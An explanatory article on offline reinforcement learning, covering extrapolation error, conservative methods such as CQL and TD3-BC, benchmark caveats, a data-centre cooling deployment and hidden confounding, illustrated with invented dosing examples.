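# Offline reinforcement learning from biased data and imperfect simulators: why learned policies can fail when deployed

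## Learning a policy without practising on the real system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In its standard form, the agent learns by trial and error, trying actions, seeing what happens, and gradually shifting towards those that bring more reward. This suits board games and video games, where mistakes do no harm, but not the daily dosing of a drug. An agent that starts out knowing nothing would have to give real patients too much or too little of the drug to learn the effects.

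*D4RL* (Fu, 2020), which introduces a benchmark of that name, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars, which cannot safely make their beginner's mistakes in traffic. *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues) adds power plants and robots, which are expensive to run and dangerous to control badly. Even a phone app that sends health prompts has little room to experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who find the prompts annoying may delete the app, which also stops the learning.

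So the agent has to learn from records of past decisions, a simulator, or both instead. A policy (a rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes) can look good on the records or in the simulator and then do badly on the real system.

### The basic terms, on one patient

In an invented example, a doctor reviews a patient's drug dose once a day. The *state* is everything about the patient that affects what happens next, and here it is either stable or unstable. The *observation* is what the agent sees, such as a blood test result. If the observation omits or blurs part of the state, the problem is *partially observable*, and two patients with the same test result may be in different states and need different doses. If the missing part also influenced the recorded decisions, it is a hidden confounder, which is a worse problem. In this example, the test always reveals the state.

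The *action* is the doctor's choice to hold the dose or raise it. *Transition probabilities*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose a stable patient stays stable the next day with probability 0.9 if the doctor holds the dose. An unstable patient becomes stable with probability 0.6 if the doctor raises the dose and 0.2 if not. These chances depend only on today's state and action, not on the patient's earlier history, which makes the problem a *Markov decision process*. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number for each step, here 1 if the patient is stable at the start of the day and 0 if unstable.

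Later rewards usually count for less. Each reward is multiplied by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and the *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a patient who is unstable on the first day and stable on the next two earns $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. Gazi and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten days in this example.

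The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return over everything chance might do:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If every patient starts out unstable, the policy "hold when stable, raise when unstable" has a value of 7.40. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from the next step on. Raising the dose of an unstable patient has an action value of 7.40. Holding it for one day and then following the policy has an action value of 6.90, so the one-day delay lowers the expected return by 0.50.

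Those figures come from the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of an action today to the values of the actions that follow it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))$$

For the unstable patient whose dose goes up, the reward today is 0. Tomorrow the patient is stable with probability 0.6, which is worth 8.77 under this policy, or still unstable with probability 0.4, which is worth 7.40. The right-hand side is $0 + 0.9 \times (0.6 \times 8.77 + 0.4 \times 7.40) = 7.40$, the same as the left.

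In a problem this small, one can solve the equations directly. In larger problems, a neural network estimates $Q$, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation. Because the estimate appears on both sides, an error in the next step's value carries over into the current step's.

### Simulator, records, or both

One option is to learn online in a simulator, by trial and error but without real consequences for mistakes. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it in simulation and then raced it as a fixed policy, with no further learning. The conditions were unusually favourable because the races took place inside the game, so the simulator was more or less the real environment, whereas a hospital has no simulator that close to reality.

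Another option is offline reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. It is easy to confuse with *off-policy* learning, in which an algorithm can reuse experience generated by another policy but normally keeps gathering new experience too. An algorithm that keeps gathering experience will soon try any action it overrates and can correct its estimate from the result, but an offline learner cannot make this correction.

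Hybrid methods use both real records and an imperfect simulator. The records come from the real system but cover only the actions people chose, so a simulator is useful for trying other actions, even though its results are only approximately right. In *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024) found that a hybrid method can do worse than a method that uses only one of the two sources.

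Two standard actor-critic algorithms appear throughout this literature. In both, one network (the critic) estimates $Q$, and another (the actor) is the policy, which training adjusts towards actions with high estimated $Q$. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), reuses past experience and trains the policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as it can, which keeps it exploring. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the training target, adds a little noise to the actions in that target, and updates the policy less often than the critics.

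TD3 is cautious because of a problem that also matters for other algorithms. In the older algorithm that TD3 modifies, the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong. As *HypEMBER* (2026) explains, this often leads to systematic overestimation of action values. TD3 counteracts the overestimation by using the lower of two estimates, but this does not supply the missing evidence about actions that nobody tried.

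### Two meanings of failure

"The policy failed when deployed" can mean that it earned less reward than its designers predicted, or that it earned less than an alternative they could have used, such as the doctors' existing routine. The example of the invented patient is enough to show the difference.

Suppose a simulator is accurate except that it gives an unstable patient a 0.9 chance of recovery after a raised dose, when the true chance is 0.6. The policy "hold when stable, raise when unstable" has a value of 8.10 in the simulator but 7.40 with real patients, a sim-to-real gap of 0.70. If the hospital's old routine was never to raise the dose, which had a value of only 4.86, patients are still much better off under the new policy, even though it performs worse than the simulator predicted.

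Suppose a hospital learns only from its own records, in which no doctor ever raised a dose. With enough records, a learner can estimate the value of always holding the dose almost exactly. It recommends holding, the only action for which it has any evidence, and predicts a value of 4.86. Real patients then average 4.86, so the offline-to-real gap is zero. The policy is still worse than that of a clinic across town, which has been raising the dose for unstable patients and achieves a value of 7.40.

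The decision to deploy a learned policy should depend on how it compares with the alternative. Before deployment, that comparison usually has to rely on a prediction of the policy's performance, so the prediction's accuracy matters.

### HalfCheetah and the D4RL datasets

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from simulated robots, particularly HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the environment's official specification, the policy receives 17 numbers at each step (8 positions and angles, 9 velocities) and returns 6 torques between −1 and 1, for the thigh, shin and foot of the front and back legs. The reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls over. The full state also includes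 the robot's horizontal position, which the observation leaves out by default. Strictly speaking, this makes the environment partially observable, but the omission is harmless because the ground is the same everywhere.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides the datasets that most offline methods train on, including four for HalfCheetah. The last column gives the score of a policy trained only to copy the recorded actions, which is called plain imitation.

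| Dataset | Source of the recorded steps | Steps | Imitation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 | 2.1 |
| medium | an SAC policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 | 36.1 |
| medium-replay | everything SAC stored on its way to the medium level | 101,000 | 38.4 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 | 35.8 |

Surprisingly, imitation did no better with the dataset in the bottom row, half of which is expert running, than with the medium data alone.

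The scores are *normalized*:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that picks torques uniformly at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The formula uses undiscounted returns, although the algorithms maximize a discounted value in training. For HalfCheetah, the expert is an SAC agent with a return of 12,135, which corresponds to a speed of a little over 12 metres per second. The random return is about −280 (inferred here from the raw and normalized results that Fu and colleagues list), so one point on the scale equals roughly 124 units of return. Some policies score below 0.

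The score of 100 is defined by SAC's performance when it can practise in the environment. When Fu and colleagues trained SAC only on the fixed medium dataset, it scored −4.3, which is worse than random torques. Imitating the same data, which is about the simplest method available, scored 36.1.

Policies trained in a faulty simulator can fail in this way too. Linial and colleagues trained SAC in a HalfCheetah simulator with gravity doubled, and the policy scored 35.1 when tested under normal gravity. TD3-BC, a version of TD3 that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, used no simulator and scored 48.3 when trained on the medium dataset, but only 12.2 when trained on the random dataset. Whether the simulator-trained policy counts as a failure therefore depends on which records are available.

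Numbers like these call for caution, partly because the "real environment" in D4RL is itself a simulator. Fu and colleagues defend this compromise on the ground that the alternatives were worse. Few laboratories could collect fresh data from a real system for every policy, and they judged off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's value from data collected under an old one, not yet reliable enough. They cite a 2017 advertising contest in which the estimates were too noisy to distinguish the top entries from the baseline, despite an enormous dataset. They also concede that the benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in any depth, and a patient's responses are much more random than a MuJoCo robot's.

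Published scores also tend to overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Researchers commonly train many versions of a policy, try each one in the test environment and report the best. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that this gives an overly optimistic view of offline learning, because a hospital cannot try out twenty dosing policies to see which one works. Fu and colleagues proposed tuning an algorithm's settings on some robots, including HalfCheetah, and measuring final performance on others. But Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still report the best checkpoint (saved snapshot) of each training run in *Minari*, a newer collection of datasets. Linial and colleagues give their main results on HalfCheetah, though they kept the settings from each algorithm's original paper, arguing that a designer would not know the simulator's errors in advance and so could not tune for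 them. A benchmark score is best read as close to the best result a method would achieve for a user who cannot test policies before choosing one.

Younis and colleagues call D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark", although it depends on software that nobody maintains any more. Their own HalfCheetah datasets, in Minari, use an expert 1.34 times as strong, so a score of 100 represents a higher return than it does in D4RL. Datasets with the same name also differ between the two. Imitating the "medium" data scores 95.2 in Minari and 36.1 in D4RL, but these scores can't be compared because both the data and the scoring scale differ.

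The D4RL datasets also have no hidden confounders, because the policies that generated them acted on the same observations that the datasets contain. Real records and simulators have several sources of error, often at once. Coverage may be poor. In Fu's example, hospital data show very sick patients receiving a drug and often dying, and mildly ill patients going home untreated and living. A naive learner could conclude that the drug kills, because the data include no very sick patients who went without it. Hidden confounding arises when a doctor or driver acted on something that nobody recorded. The simulator's dynamics may be wrong, as with the doubled gravity. Observations and actions may not match between the training source and the real system, as when a driving simulator offers "change lane left" but the real car needs a steering angle. The optimizer also exploits whatever errors are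 present, because it searches for the action with the highest estimated value, and an action can rank highest only because its estimate is too high.

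## Actions the data never tried

Offline learning can fail even when every record is accurate, because training requires value estimates for actions that aren't in the data. In an invented problem with a single state that repeats forever, every record shows action $a_1$, which gives a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing $a_1$ has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Action $a_2$ gives no reward, but it was never tried, and the learner's estimate of its value happens to be 12.

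Many offline algorithms build on Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy rather than of a given one. Its update takes the Bellman equation and puts a maximum over all actions where the policy's next action used to be:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The update for $a_1$ gives $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. The bad guess about $a_2$ has inflated the estimate for $a_1$, the one action with good data. The policy picks $a_2$ because its estimate of 12 is still higher, and earns 0.

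No record contains $a_2$, so no update changes its estimate. An online learner would try $a_2$ once, receive nothing, lower the estimate to $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$ and switch to $a_1$. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem *extrapolation error*. Unseen combinations of state and action get unrealistic values because the data do not match what the current policy would do. They note that an overestimate can help online, because it leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

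They also proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset, at least when the values are stored in a table, converges to the exact solution of a different problem. In that problem, each recorded action leads to next states with the same frequencies as in the data, and each untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. In the example, $a_2$ ends the episode with a reward of 12. Taking it immediately is the best plan in that problem, because waiting a step is worth only 11.8.

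This can happen even when the guesses are right on average. The true value of taking $a_2$ once and then returning to $a_1$ is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Suppose there are twenty untried actions like it, and the learner's guesses scatter around 9 with a standard deviation of 1. Each guess has about a 16% chance of exceeding 10, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty does, which is enough to push the maximum above 10.

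Neural networks can make matters worse, because raising the estimate for one action tends to raise the estimates for similar actions. If the network always rates $a_2$ 20% above $a_1$, each update multiplies the estimate for $a_1$ by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ and adds 1, so the estimate grows without limit.

Fujimoto and colleagues saw unstable or diverging value estimates when they trained DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 modifies, on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned from the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour and soon drifted to non-expert actions that its critic overrated. The problem extends beyond robots with continuous torques. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*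 (2019) reports that the algorithms of the time, trained on fixed data from Atari games, did worse than the policy that had produced the data.

Missing actions are the main cause, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two more. The data may include an action too few times to show how often each outcome follows it. Training also gives more weight to errors in situations that are common in the data, and the new policy may encounter those situations more or less often.

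### How the remedies work

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy from Fujimoto and colleagues, limits which actions the policy can choose. One network generates actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the critic selects among them. In the example, the network would generate only $a_1$. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments, a tabular version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

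TD3-BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), replaces the limit with a penalty for departing from the recorded action:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average } |Q(s,a)|}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the estimated value gets relative to imitation. The method needs continuous actions, so let the action be a number $p$ from 0 to 1, with $a_1$ at 0 and $a_2$ at 1. Suppose the critic's estimate rises linearly from 10 to 12 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, while the true reward falls linearly from 1 to 0. With $\alpha = 2.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the objective $0.25(10 + 2p) - p^2$ is highest at $p = 0.25$. That policy gets a reward of 0.75 per step, for a value of 7.5. Without the penalty, the policy would choose $p = 1$ and get no reward, and the same happens with $\alpha = 10$. The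 penalty limits the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't correct the estimate. With $\alpha = 2.5$, it would also keep the policy at $p = 0.25$ if the critic were right.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the critic instead:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

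The second term is the usual Bellman error. The first is a smoothed maximum over all actions minus the average over recorded ones, which is large when an unrecorded action has the highest estimate. With estimates of 10 for $a_1$ and 12 for $a_2$, the smoothed maximum is 12.13 and the bracket is 2.13. Training can shrink the bracket by lowering the estimate for $a_2$, and the Bellman error doesn't counteract this because $a_2$ has no records. If that estimate falls to 8 while the estimate for $a_1$ is at 10, the bracket is only 0.13. The target for $a_1$ then no longer depends on $a_2$, so the estimate for $a_1$ settles back towards 10 as the estimate for $a_2$ falls further. The policy picks $a_1$ and earns 10. But CQL would have lowered the estimate for $a_2$ in exactly the same way if $a_2$ really paid 2 per step and was worth 20.

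Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), never asks about unrecorded actions at all. It learns a separate state value $V(s)$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is an ordinary average over the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best of them. The policy copies recorded actions, giving each a weight of $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$.

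With only $a_1$ in the data, $V$ is 10, and IQL never uses the guess of 12. To see what $\tau$ does, suppose half the records show a third action that pays 0.5. Then $V = 5 + 5\tau$, which is 7.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 9.5 at $\tau = 0.9$. With $\beta = 3$, the policy chooses $a_1$ about 82% of the time. IQL cannot find a good untried action, and its policy doesn't always choose the best recorded one.

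A learner that stays with recorded actions can still improve on the recorded behavior by combining the good parts of different attempts. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) trained IQL on the log of SAC's training in simulation. On one task, in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances, SAC scored 72 and IQL scored 146 with the same budget of 1,050,000 steps. But the standard errors were over 30 points, and SAC's log includes far more exploration than most hospital or factory records.

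MOPO (Yu and colleagues, 2020) does consider untried actions. It trains several models of the environment on the records, lets the policy practise in them, and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the models are. Suppose they predict that $a_2$ pays 1.2 per step, which would be worth 12, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and have almost no uncertainty about $a_1$. With $\lambda = 1$, $a_2$ counts as paying 0.7, a value of 7, and the policy correctly stays with $a_1$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it counts as paying 1.1, a value of 11, and the policy picks it and earns nothing. MOPO can find a good action that nobody tried, but only by relying on $u$. If all the models make the same mistake with confidence, the penalty is close to zero and the result is model exploitation.

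### What pessimism can guarantee

All these methods are forms of pessimism. The standard theory is in "Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" by Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), whose algorithm subtracts a margin from each estimate, large enough to cover the likely error. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's estimated value after these subtractions and $\Gamma(\pi)$ for the total margin along the path it would follow. If the margins really do cover the errors, then

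$$J(\pi) - 2\Gamma(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi)$$

The learner chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$, so for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\Gamma(\pi)$$

Only the margin of the comparison policy $\pi$ appears at the end, so the data don't need to cover every action, or even every action the learner considered. They need to cover the policy that the learner is supposed to match. When the values fit in a table, the coverage condition is that for some constant $c > 0$,

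$$n(s,a) \ge c\, N\, d^\pi(s,a)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded episodes, $n(s,a)$ counts the records of action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ would take that action there. Under this condition, the possible shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Jin, Yang and Wang take the best policy as their comparison, but the argument works for any policy that the data cover.

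In the example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 2 per step, so that any policy is worth between 0 and 20. If the records leave a margin of 0.5 on the value of $a_1$, the learned policy is worth at least $10 - 1 = 9$. The margin on $a_2$ has to be 12, because the guess is 12 and the true value could be 0. The theorem then guarantees only that the learned policy is no more than 24 worse than $a_2$, which rules nothing out because values can differ by at most 20. If $a_2$ really gave a reward of 2 per step, the learner would lose half the available value and the theorem would still hold.

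The hospital whose doctors never raised a dose is in the same position. A learner can use its records to match the results of holding the dose, but not those of the better policy across town. Coverage can also decline from one deployment to the next. Gazi and colleagues point out that the people in a new deployment may differ a lot from those in an earlier one, even when the earlier data are extensive.

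Valid margins exist for tables and for models that are linear in known features. Nobody has comparable margins for large neural networks, so CQL and the other practical methods use substitutes, and users have to tune the strength of these substitutes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists each family of methods' closed-loop guarantees, which ensure that a system will stay stable and within its limits while the controller runs. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, including the offline kind, is "none intrinsic".

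### Are the remedies too cautious?

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing offline methods stay too close to the data. Industrial logs mostly come from controllers that keep a system near a few familiar settings, a pattern the NeoRL and NeoRL-2 benchmarks are designed to reproduce. A policy that stays near those settings has little room to improve on them. Zhan and colleagues are promoting a competing method, but the dial example supports their point, since TD3-BC stays close to the data there whether or not the critic is accurate.

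Weakening the penalty does not solve the problem, because the data look the same whether the reward for $a_2$ is 0 or 2. Safely departing further from the data requires another source of information, and Zhan and colleagues use physics. They train one model to predict how a server room changes and another to predict the change in reverse, and require the two to agree, since the basic laws of motion work in both directions of time. Their policy objective is that of TD3-BC with a further penalty on actions for which the two models disagree. The policy is still penalized for departing from the data, but the models' agreement provides some evidence about which departures are plausible.

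They tested it in a commercial data centre in China, in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing site. PID controllers, a standard type of feedback controller, had been running the 11 air-cooling units in room A and the 10 in room B. They used no simulator and trained the policy on the rooms' own logs, recorded at five-minute intervals, with about 180,000 records over 20 months for room A and 140,000 over 15 months for room B. Both datasets are well below the million steps typical of D4RL, although the problem is much larger. The policy set the fan speed and cold-water valve of each unit, and its reward penalized energy use and high temperatures.

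The operator first let the policy control four units per room, then six, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues report that over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the rooms had no temperature violations and used 14 to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy. Most of the saving came from slower fans. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 7% slower uses about 20% less power.

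The percentages cover only the air-cooling units. In room A, these used 4.3 to 4.4 units of energy for every 100 used by the servers under the old controllers, and 3.4 when the policy ran everything, so the best result saved energy equal to about 1% of what the servers used. That result compares a single day in November with two days in May, but two other tests make the season a less likely explanation. The ratio fell when the policy took over in the autumn, with server load and water temperature steady. It was also lower at every load during a 14-day run of the policy in June and July than in the next 14 days under the old controllers. All the figures come from the system's developers, though they appeared in a peer-reviewed paper. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% saving at Google for lacking peer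 review and reproducibility.

Zhan and colleagues could not try other learning methods on live servers, so they built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. CQL saved energy there but let the room overheat, so it was not cautious enough, rather than too cautious. Their own method stayed within the temperature limit at all three server loads and had the best energy efficiency. Results from one small room don't establish how CQL behaves in general, but they show that a method called "conservative" can still be unsafe on a particular system.

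### Choosing a policy with few real trials

Different algorithms and settings produce different policies from the same data, so someone still has to decide which one to deploy. Zhan and colleagues screened their policies before giving them control, using off-policy evaluation and inspecting the actions each one recommended. Two papers from 2026 examine how much a limited number of real trials would add to this kind of screening.

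Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 simulated-robot datasets, using four algorithms with four settings each. They then compared ways to spend a fixed budget of steps in the test environment. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy that fine-tuning (further training) any candidate within the budget could have produced.

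| Strategy | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the policy with the best off-policy estimate, without trials | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Try every candidate, deploy the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tune the policy with the best off-policy estimate | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Switch between candidates while fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Some scores fall with the larger budget because the best reachable policy gets better.

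With the smaller budget, each candidate can be tried for 10,000 steps, or about ten full-length episodes. That was enough to raise the score from 31.0 to 78.5, close to the 79.0 scored by the best of the 16 untuned policies. Fine-tuning a single policy was much less reliable. It helped Hopper when the data came from random actions, where even the best candidate scored only 3.8. It was a poor use of the budget for Walker, a two-legged robot, with medium-expert data. Fine-tuning the policy with the best off-policy estimate led to a score of 6.1, even though one candidate already scored 100. Su and colleagues also found existing fine-tuning methods ineffective overall.

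The switching method fine-tunes one candidate for 10,000 steps, tests it for another 10,000, and forecasts its future scores from its past ones. It then repeats this with the candidate that has the highest optimistic forecast, and at the end returns the best policy it has tested. A budget of 160,000 steps allows only eight rounds, so it can't try all 16 candidates. It uses the off-policy estimates to decide which to try first, and they seem more useful for that than for picking the best one. The method's lead of 6.5 points over simple testing is modest, given standard deviations of about 7 across four repetitions.

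A follow-up, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), used newer datasets and a budget of a million steps. The best untuned policy averaged only 28.6, while fine-tuning one candidate chosen at random reached 64.3. With this much practice, fine-tuning mattered more than picking the best policy at the start. Dividing the budget equally among all 16 candidates reached 63.1, and a revised switching method reached 82.3. The switching method did worst on a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where candidates improved little for a long time and the method could use up its budget searching for one that improved.

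Both papers used simulated robots, for which these are small amounts of interaction. At HalfCheetah's 0.05 seconds per step, 160,000 steps take a little over two hours. At the data centre's rate of one decision every five minutes, they would take about a year and a half. The 2,000-hour deployment there included only about 24,000 decisions. For a doctor who adjusts a dose once a day, 160,000 steps would take 438 patient-years.

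## Decisions whose reasons were not recorded

A hidden confounder can lead a learner to the wrong action even when the records contain thousands of examples of each action. Linial and colleagues give the examples of a driver who acts on eye contact with another driver and a clinician who acts on how a patient looks, but the records include neither cue.

The problem can be drawn as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. One arrow runs from the treatment to the outcome and represents the effect the learner is meant to measure. A hidden confounder, $z$, has arrows to both the treatment and the outcome but is not recorded in the data. Patients who got different treatments therefore also differ in $z$, and their outcomes reflect both differences. A learned policy chooses treatments without access to $z$, so deploying it removes the arrow from $z$ to the treatment, and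 the association between treatment and outcome in the data no longer holds.

For a single state, the two averages that a learner can confuse, as given by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, are

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid a] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, z]\,P(z \mid a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid do(a)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, z]\,P(z)$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that someone sets the action to $a$ regardless of $z$. The records give the average on the left, but a policy's value depends on the average on the right. The two averages differ only in their weights, so they are equal if $z$ has the same distribution under every action.

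### A worse treatment that looks better

Linial and colleagues give an example with two actions and success rates that depend on $z$. To give it a setting, let $z = 1$ mean that a patient looks robust and $z = 0$ that the patient looks frail. Action $a_1$ is a strong treatment and $a_0$ a mild one. The doctors give the strong treatment to frail patients only, and nobody records who looked frail. (The paper misprints the condition for the rate of 1/6.)

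| Patients | Share | Success with $a_1$ | Success with $a_0$ | Doctors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ($z=1$) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | $a_0$ |
| Frail ($z=0$) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | $a_1$ |
| True rate over all patients | | 5/12 | 5/18 | |
| Rate in the records | | 1/4 | 1/3 | |

The strong treatment is better for both groups. It looks worse in the records because only frail patients received it.

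A learner that treats the records as unbiased will recommend the mild treatment and predict a success rate of 0.333, but the true rate is 0.278. The doctors' routine succeeds in $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = 0.306$ of cases, so the new policy does worse than the routine it replaces. Giving everyone the strong treatment would have raised the rate to 0.417.

More records of the same kind would not help. With a million records, the standard error of each rate is below 0.001, but the rates are still 1/4 and 1/3. The margins that Jin, Yang and Wang subtract for pessimism also shrink, because they cover only sampling error. The error arises because the examples of each action come from the wrong mix of patients, not because coverage is poor, since the learner has over 300,000 examples of each action.

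Linial and colleagues also distinguish hidden confounding from partial observability. If the doctors had not noticed frailty either, both treatments would have gone to the same mix of patients, and the records would have shown 5/12 and 5/18. The problem would still be partially observable, but not confounded. In other problems like this, a policy loses reward because it does not observe $z$, but the records would still rank the actions correctly.

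### What the records can settle

Even without $z$, the records limit what the true rates can be. The strong treatment went to a third of the patients and worked for a quarter of those who received it. If the other two thirds had received it, it might have worked for anywhere from none to all of them. Its true rate therefore lies between $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = 0.083$ and $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac23 = 0.75$. The same reasoning puts the mild treatment between 0.222 and 0.556. Because the ranges overlap, we cannot tell which treatment is better from records like these, no matter how many we collect.

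A cautious learner might choose the treatment with the better worst case, but that is again the mild one. The lower limit for each treatment's recovery rate is the share of all patients who received it and recovered, so this rule favours treatments the doctors gave often. It also guarantees a recovery rate of only 0.222 here, below the 0.306 that the doctors already achieve.

A randomized trial would answer the question, because a coin toss would assign the treatment regardless of how a patient looks. With about 180 patients per treatment, a standard test at the 5% level would detect a difference of this size four times out of five. If a trial is impossible, the learner needs an assumption that cannot come from the records.

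### Proxies, instruments and limits on the bias

One option is to find a *proxy*, a recorded variable that carries information about $z$. Suppose a nurse's note describes each patient as robust or frail and is right 80% of the time for both groups. If 60% of the notes say "robust", the true share of robust patients is $(0.6 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 2/3$. Applying the same correction within each combination of treatment and outcome recovers each treatment's success rate in each group, provided that both groups received both treatments. If the notes were right only half the time, the denominator would be zero, because the notes would carry no information about $z$.

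In practice nobody knows how accurate the notes are, so these methods usually need a second proxy to estimate their accuracy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses this approach to learn a model of the environment from confounded records. The method requires an invertibility condition, which is the matrix equivalent of requiring a nonzero denominator.

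Another option is to use an *instrument*, something that affects the outcome only through its effect on the action. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses the example of airline tickets. Fares and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner could conclude that higher fares sell more tickets. Fuel costs also raise fares, but passengers don't consider them when deciding when to travel. If a rise in fuel costs adds \$10 to the fare and sales drop by 20 seats, the learner can estimate that each extra dollar loses about two seats, without holiday demand distorting the estimate.

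That conclusion depends on fuel costs affecting sales only through fares. If higher fuel costs also make driving more expensive, some drivers may switch to flying, and the estimate will be wrong. Sales data alone cannot rule this out. Shao concedes that such methods often need strong assumptions that real data may not meet.

*Sensitivity analysis* requires only an assumed limit on how strongly $z$ influenced the decisions. The analyst then calculates the range of values that are still possible. Suppose $z$ can change the probability of a treatment by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. The true odds of success then lie between the recorded odds divided by $\Gamma$ and the recorded odds multiplied by $\Gamma$. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 3 for the strong treatment and 1 to 2 for the mild one. If $\Gamma$ is below about 1.22, these ranges do not overlap and the mild treatment must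 be better.

The doctors' choices depended entirely on $z$, so the true $\Gamma$ is infinite, and an analyst who assumed 1.2 would have been confident in a wrong result. Analysts have to choose $\Gamma$ based on knowledge of how people made the decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone has collected data that resolve the confounding.

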